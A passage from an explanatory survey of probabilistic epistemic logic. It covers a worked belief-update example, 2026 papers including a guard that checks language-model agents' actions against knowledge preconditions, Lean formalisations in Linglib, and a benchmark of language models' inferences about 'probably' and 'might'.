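| no rain, "wet" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| no rain, "dry" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

Ann's weight for rain rises to about 0.78. Bob's becomes 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, if he heard "wet", and 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16, if he heard "dry". Ann knows that Bob's weight is one of these two numbers, and she gives probability 0.867 to the higher one. Before the call she knew that his weight was 0.6. An announcement can only remove worlds, but this call turned two worlds into four, because Ann is now also unsure which word the forecaster said.

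According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, these early systems covered only finite probability spaces. Joshua Sack extended them in 2009 to spaces with their own collections of measurable events.

### Work in 2026

*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* uses examples about automated bidders. Bidder A's decision whether to bid high depends on how likely it is that B knows the item is rare. One formula has degree of truth 1 if w_A(K_B rare) is at least 0.7, and otherwise 1 minus the shortfall, so a weight of 0.5 gives a degree of 0.8. The formula means that the weight isn't much below 0.7. An extra operator turns it into Fagin and Halpern's yes-or-no statement w_A(K_B rare) ≥ 0.7.

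Another example is A's probability that B will fold after an aggressive bid. The formula gives the total weight of the states in which B folds in every possible outcome of the bid. If B decides by tossing a coin after seeing the bid, both responses are possible in every state, so this weight is 0, although B folds with probability 1/2. The modeller can avoid this by making B's response part of the state, or by giving the outcomes likelihoods, as in the robot example.

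In *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, Wang (2026) specifies when an attacker has identified a private fact, such as someone's illness. If the attacker gives three possible illnesses probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, at a threshold of 0.6 he has settled on the first, though it may be the wrong one. Wang allows only thresholds above 1/2, so at most one value can qualify. If the three possible illnesses are listed in advance, an "or" of three weight inequalities expresses the same condition. Wang's new operator is useful when there is no such list.

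Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, want to control groups of language models by checking each action before it happens. When a model proposes an action, a separate component, the guard, permits it only if the action's precondition is true in an exact record of what each agent knows. In their example, three agents each start with one secret, and when one agent calls another, the two share every secret they have. The guard permits agent a to call agent b only if a doesn't yet know b's secret. If the model proposes the same call again, the guard refuses it and reports which condition failed.

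In this model the worlds are sequences of calls, and each agent's probabilities come from a lottery like van Eijck's. Nasiri and colleagues proved that as long as the weights stay positive, changing them never changes what an agent knows, and so never changes what the guard permits. They also proved that an algorithm can evaluate the guard's conditions in this setting if no knowledge operator occurs inside another. The probabilities can affect what the language model proposes, but they contribute nothing to the guarantee. Nasiri and colleagues have specified this system but not built it, so it is not yet known whether it improves coordination.

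Some of the logics' theorems have been checked in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is correct. Linglib, a Lean library of linguistic theories, encodes Fagin and Halpern's 1994 models in *Knowledge-Probability Structures*. It includes a proof that knowledge implies probability 1 under the consistency condition, the four-world example showing that the two definitions of probabilistic common knowledge differ, and a proof of a form of Miller's principle, w_i(φ) ≥ b · w_i(w_i(φ) ≥ b). If the agent's measure is the same at every world she can't rule out, then w_i(φ) ≥ b is true at all of these worlds or at none, so the right side is b if it is true and 0 if it is false.

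Lean can't check whether Linglib's definitions match Fagin and Halpern's. Linglib has no sample spaces, so its uniformity condition is the one they call state-determined probability. Their example of a coin with unknown bias satisfies their uniformity condition but not Linglib's.

### Systems that don't use the proof rules

Few working systems run the proof systems of Fagin and Halpern's logics. Most reason about uncertainty with graphical models, which break a large distribution into small tables linking a few variables each, or with probabilistic programs or trained neural networks. Engineers have little reason to replace these with axioms for weights, since a proof of a bound can be exponentially long and the bound is often wide.

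The defence of these logics is that they define what the answers mean, whatever method produces them. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) test this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 language models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might", built from 15 templates. One valid template goes from "probably rain and wind" to "probably rain", and one invalid template goes from "probably rain" and "probably wind" to "probably rain and wind". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those where it is "no". Only 9 models scored better than chance, because most models favoured one answer whatever the question.

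The wording of a negated question, such as "is it incorrect that" or "is it not correct that", changed the models' accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Hasan and colleagues note that "is it not probable that" can sound like an invitation to agree, so part of this gap may come from ordinary English usage. Most of the models had open weights, and the closed ones included GPT-5.4-mini, so the result may not hold for the strongest closed models.

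The logic of weights can also be used to check the benchmark's answers. Hasan and colleagues read "probably φ" as "φ has probability at least 0.5" and treat the inference from "probably φ" to "not probably not φ" as valid. It fails when the probability is exactly 0.5, so it is valid only if "probably" means more than 0.5. They also describe as valid the inference from "probably, if φ then ψ" to "ψ is at least as likely as φ". Suppose φ is true without ψ with probability 0.4, and otherwise neither is true. Then "if φ then ψ" has probability 0.6, but φ has probability 0.4 and ψ has probability 0. The inference would be valid if the conditional were certain. Their sample question for a related pattern does state the conditional outright, so the mistake may be only in the description. The logic also gives a way to find such counterexamples, by solving a small linear program.

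The reasoning can take place before a robot runs. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) discusses compiling a belief-based program into a reactive plan, in which the next action depends only on what the robot senses now. The belief-based program can be exponentially shorter than the reactive plan, and it is the version a designer can read and check.

This defence is weakest for trained networks. The Kalman filter's assumptions about sensors and movements are explicit, so Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque could show that it gives the right answers. A network that returns "0.7" has no stated set of worlds or likelihoods. When a question contains all its premises, as in the benchmark, we can check the network's answer against the logic. When the answer depends on what the network learned in training, we can use the logic to show that its probabilities are inconsistent, but not that 0.7 was wrong.
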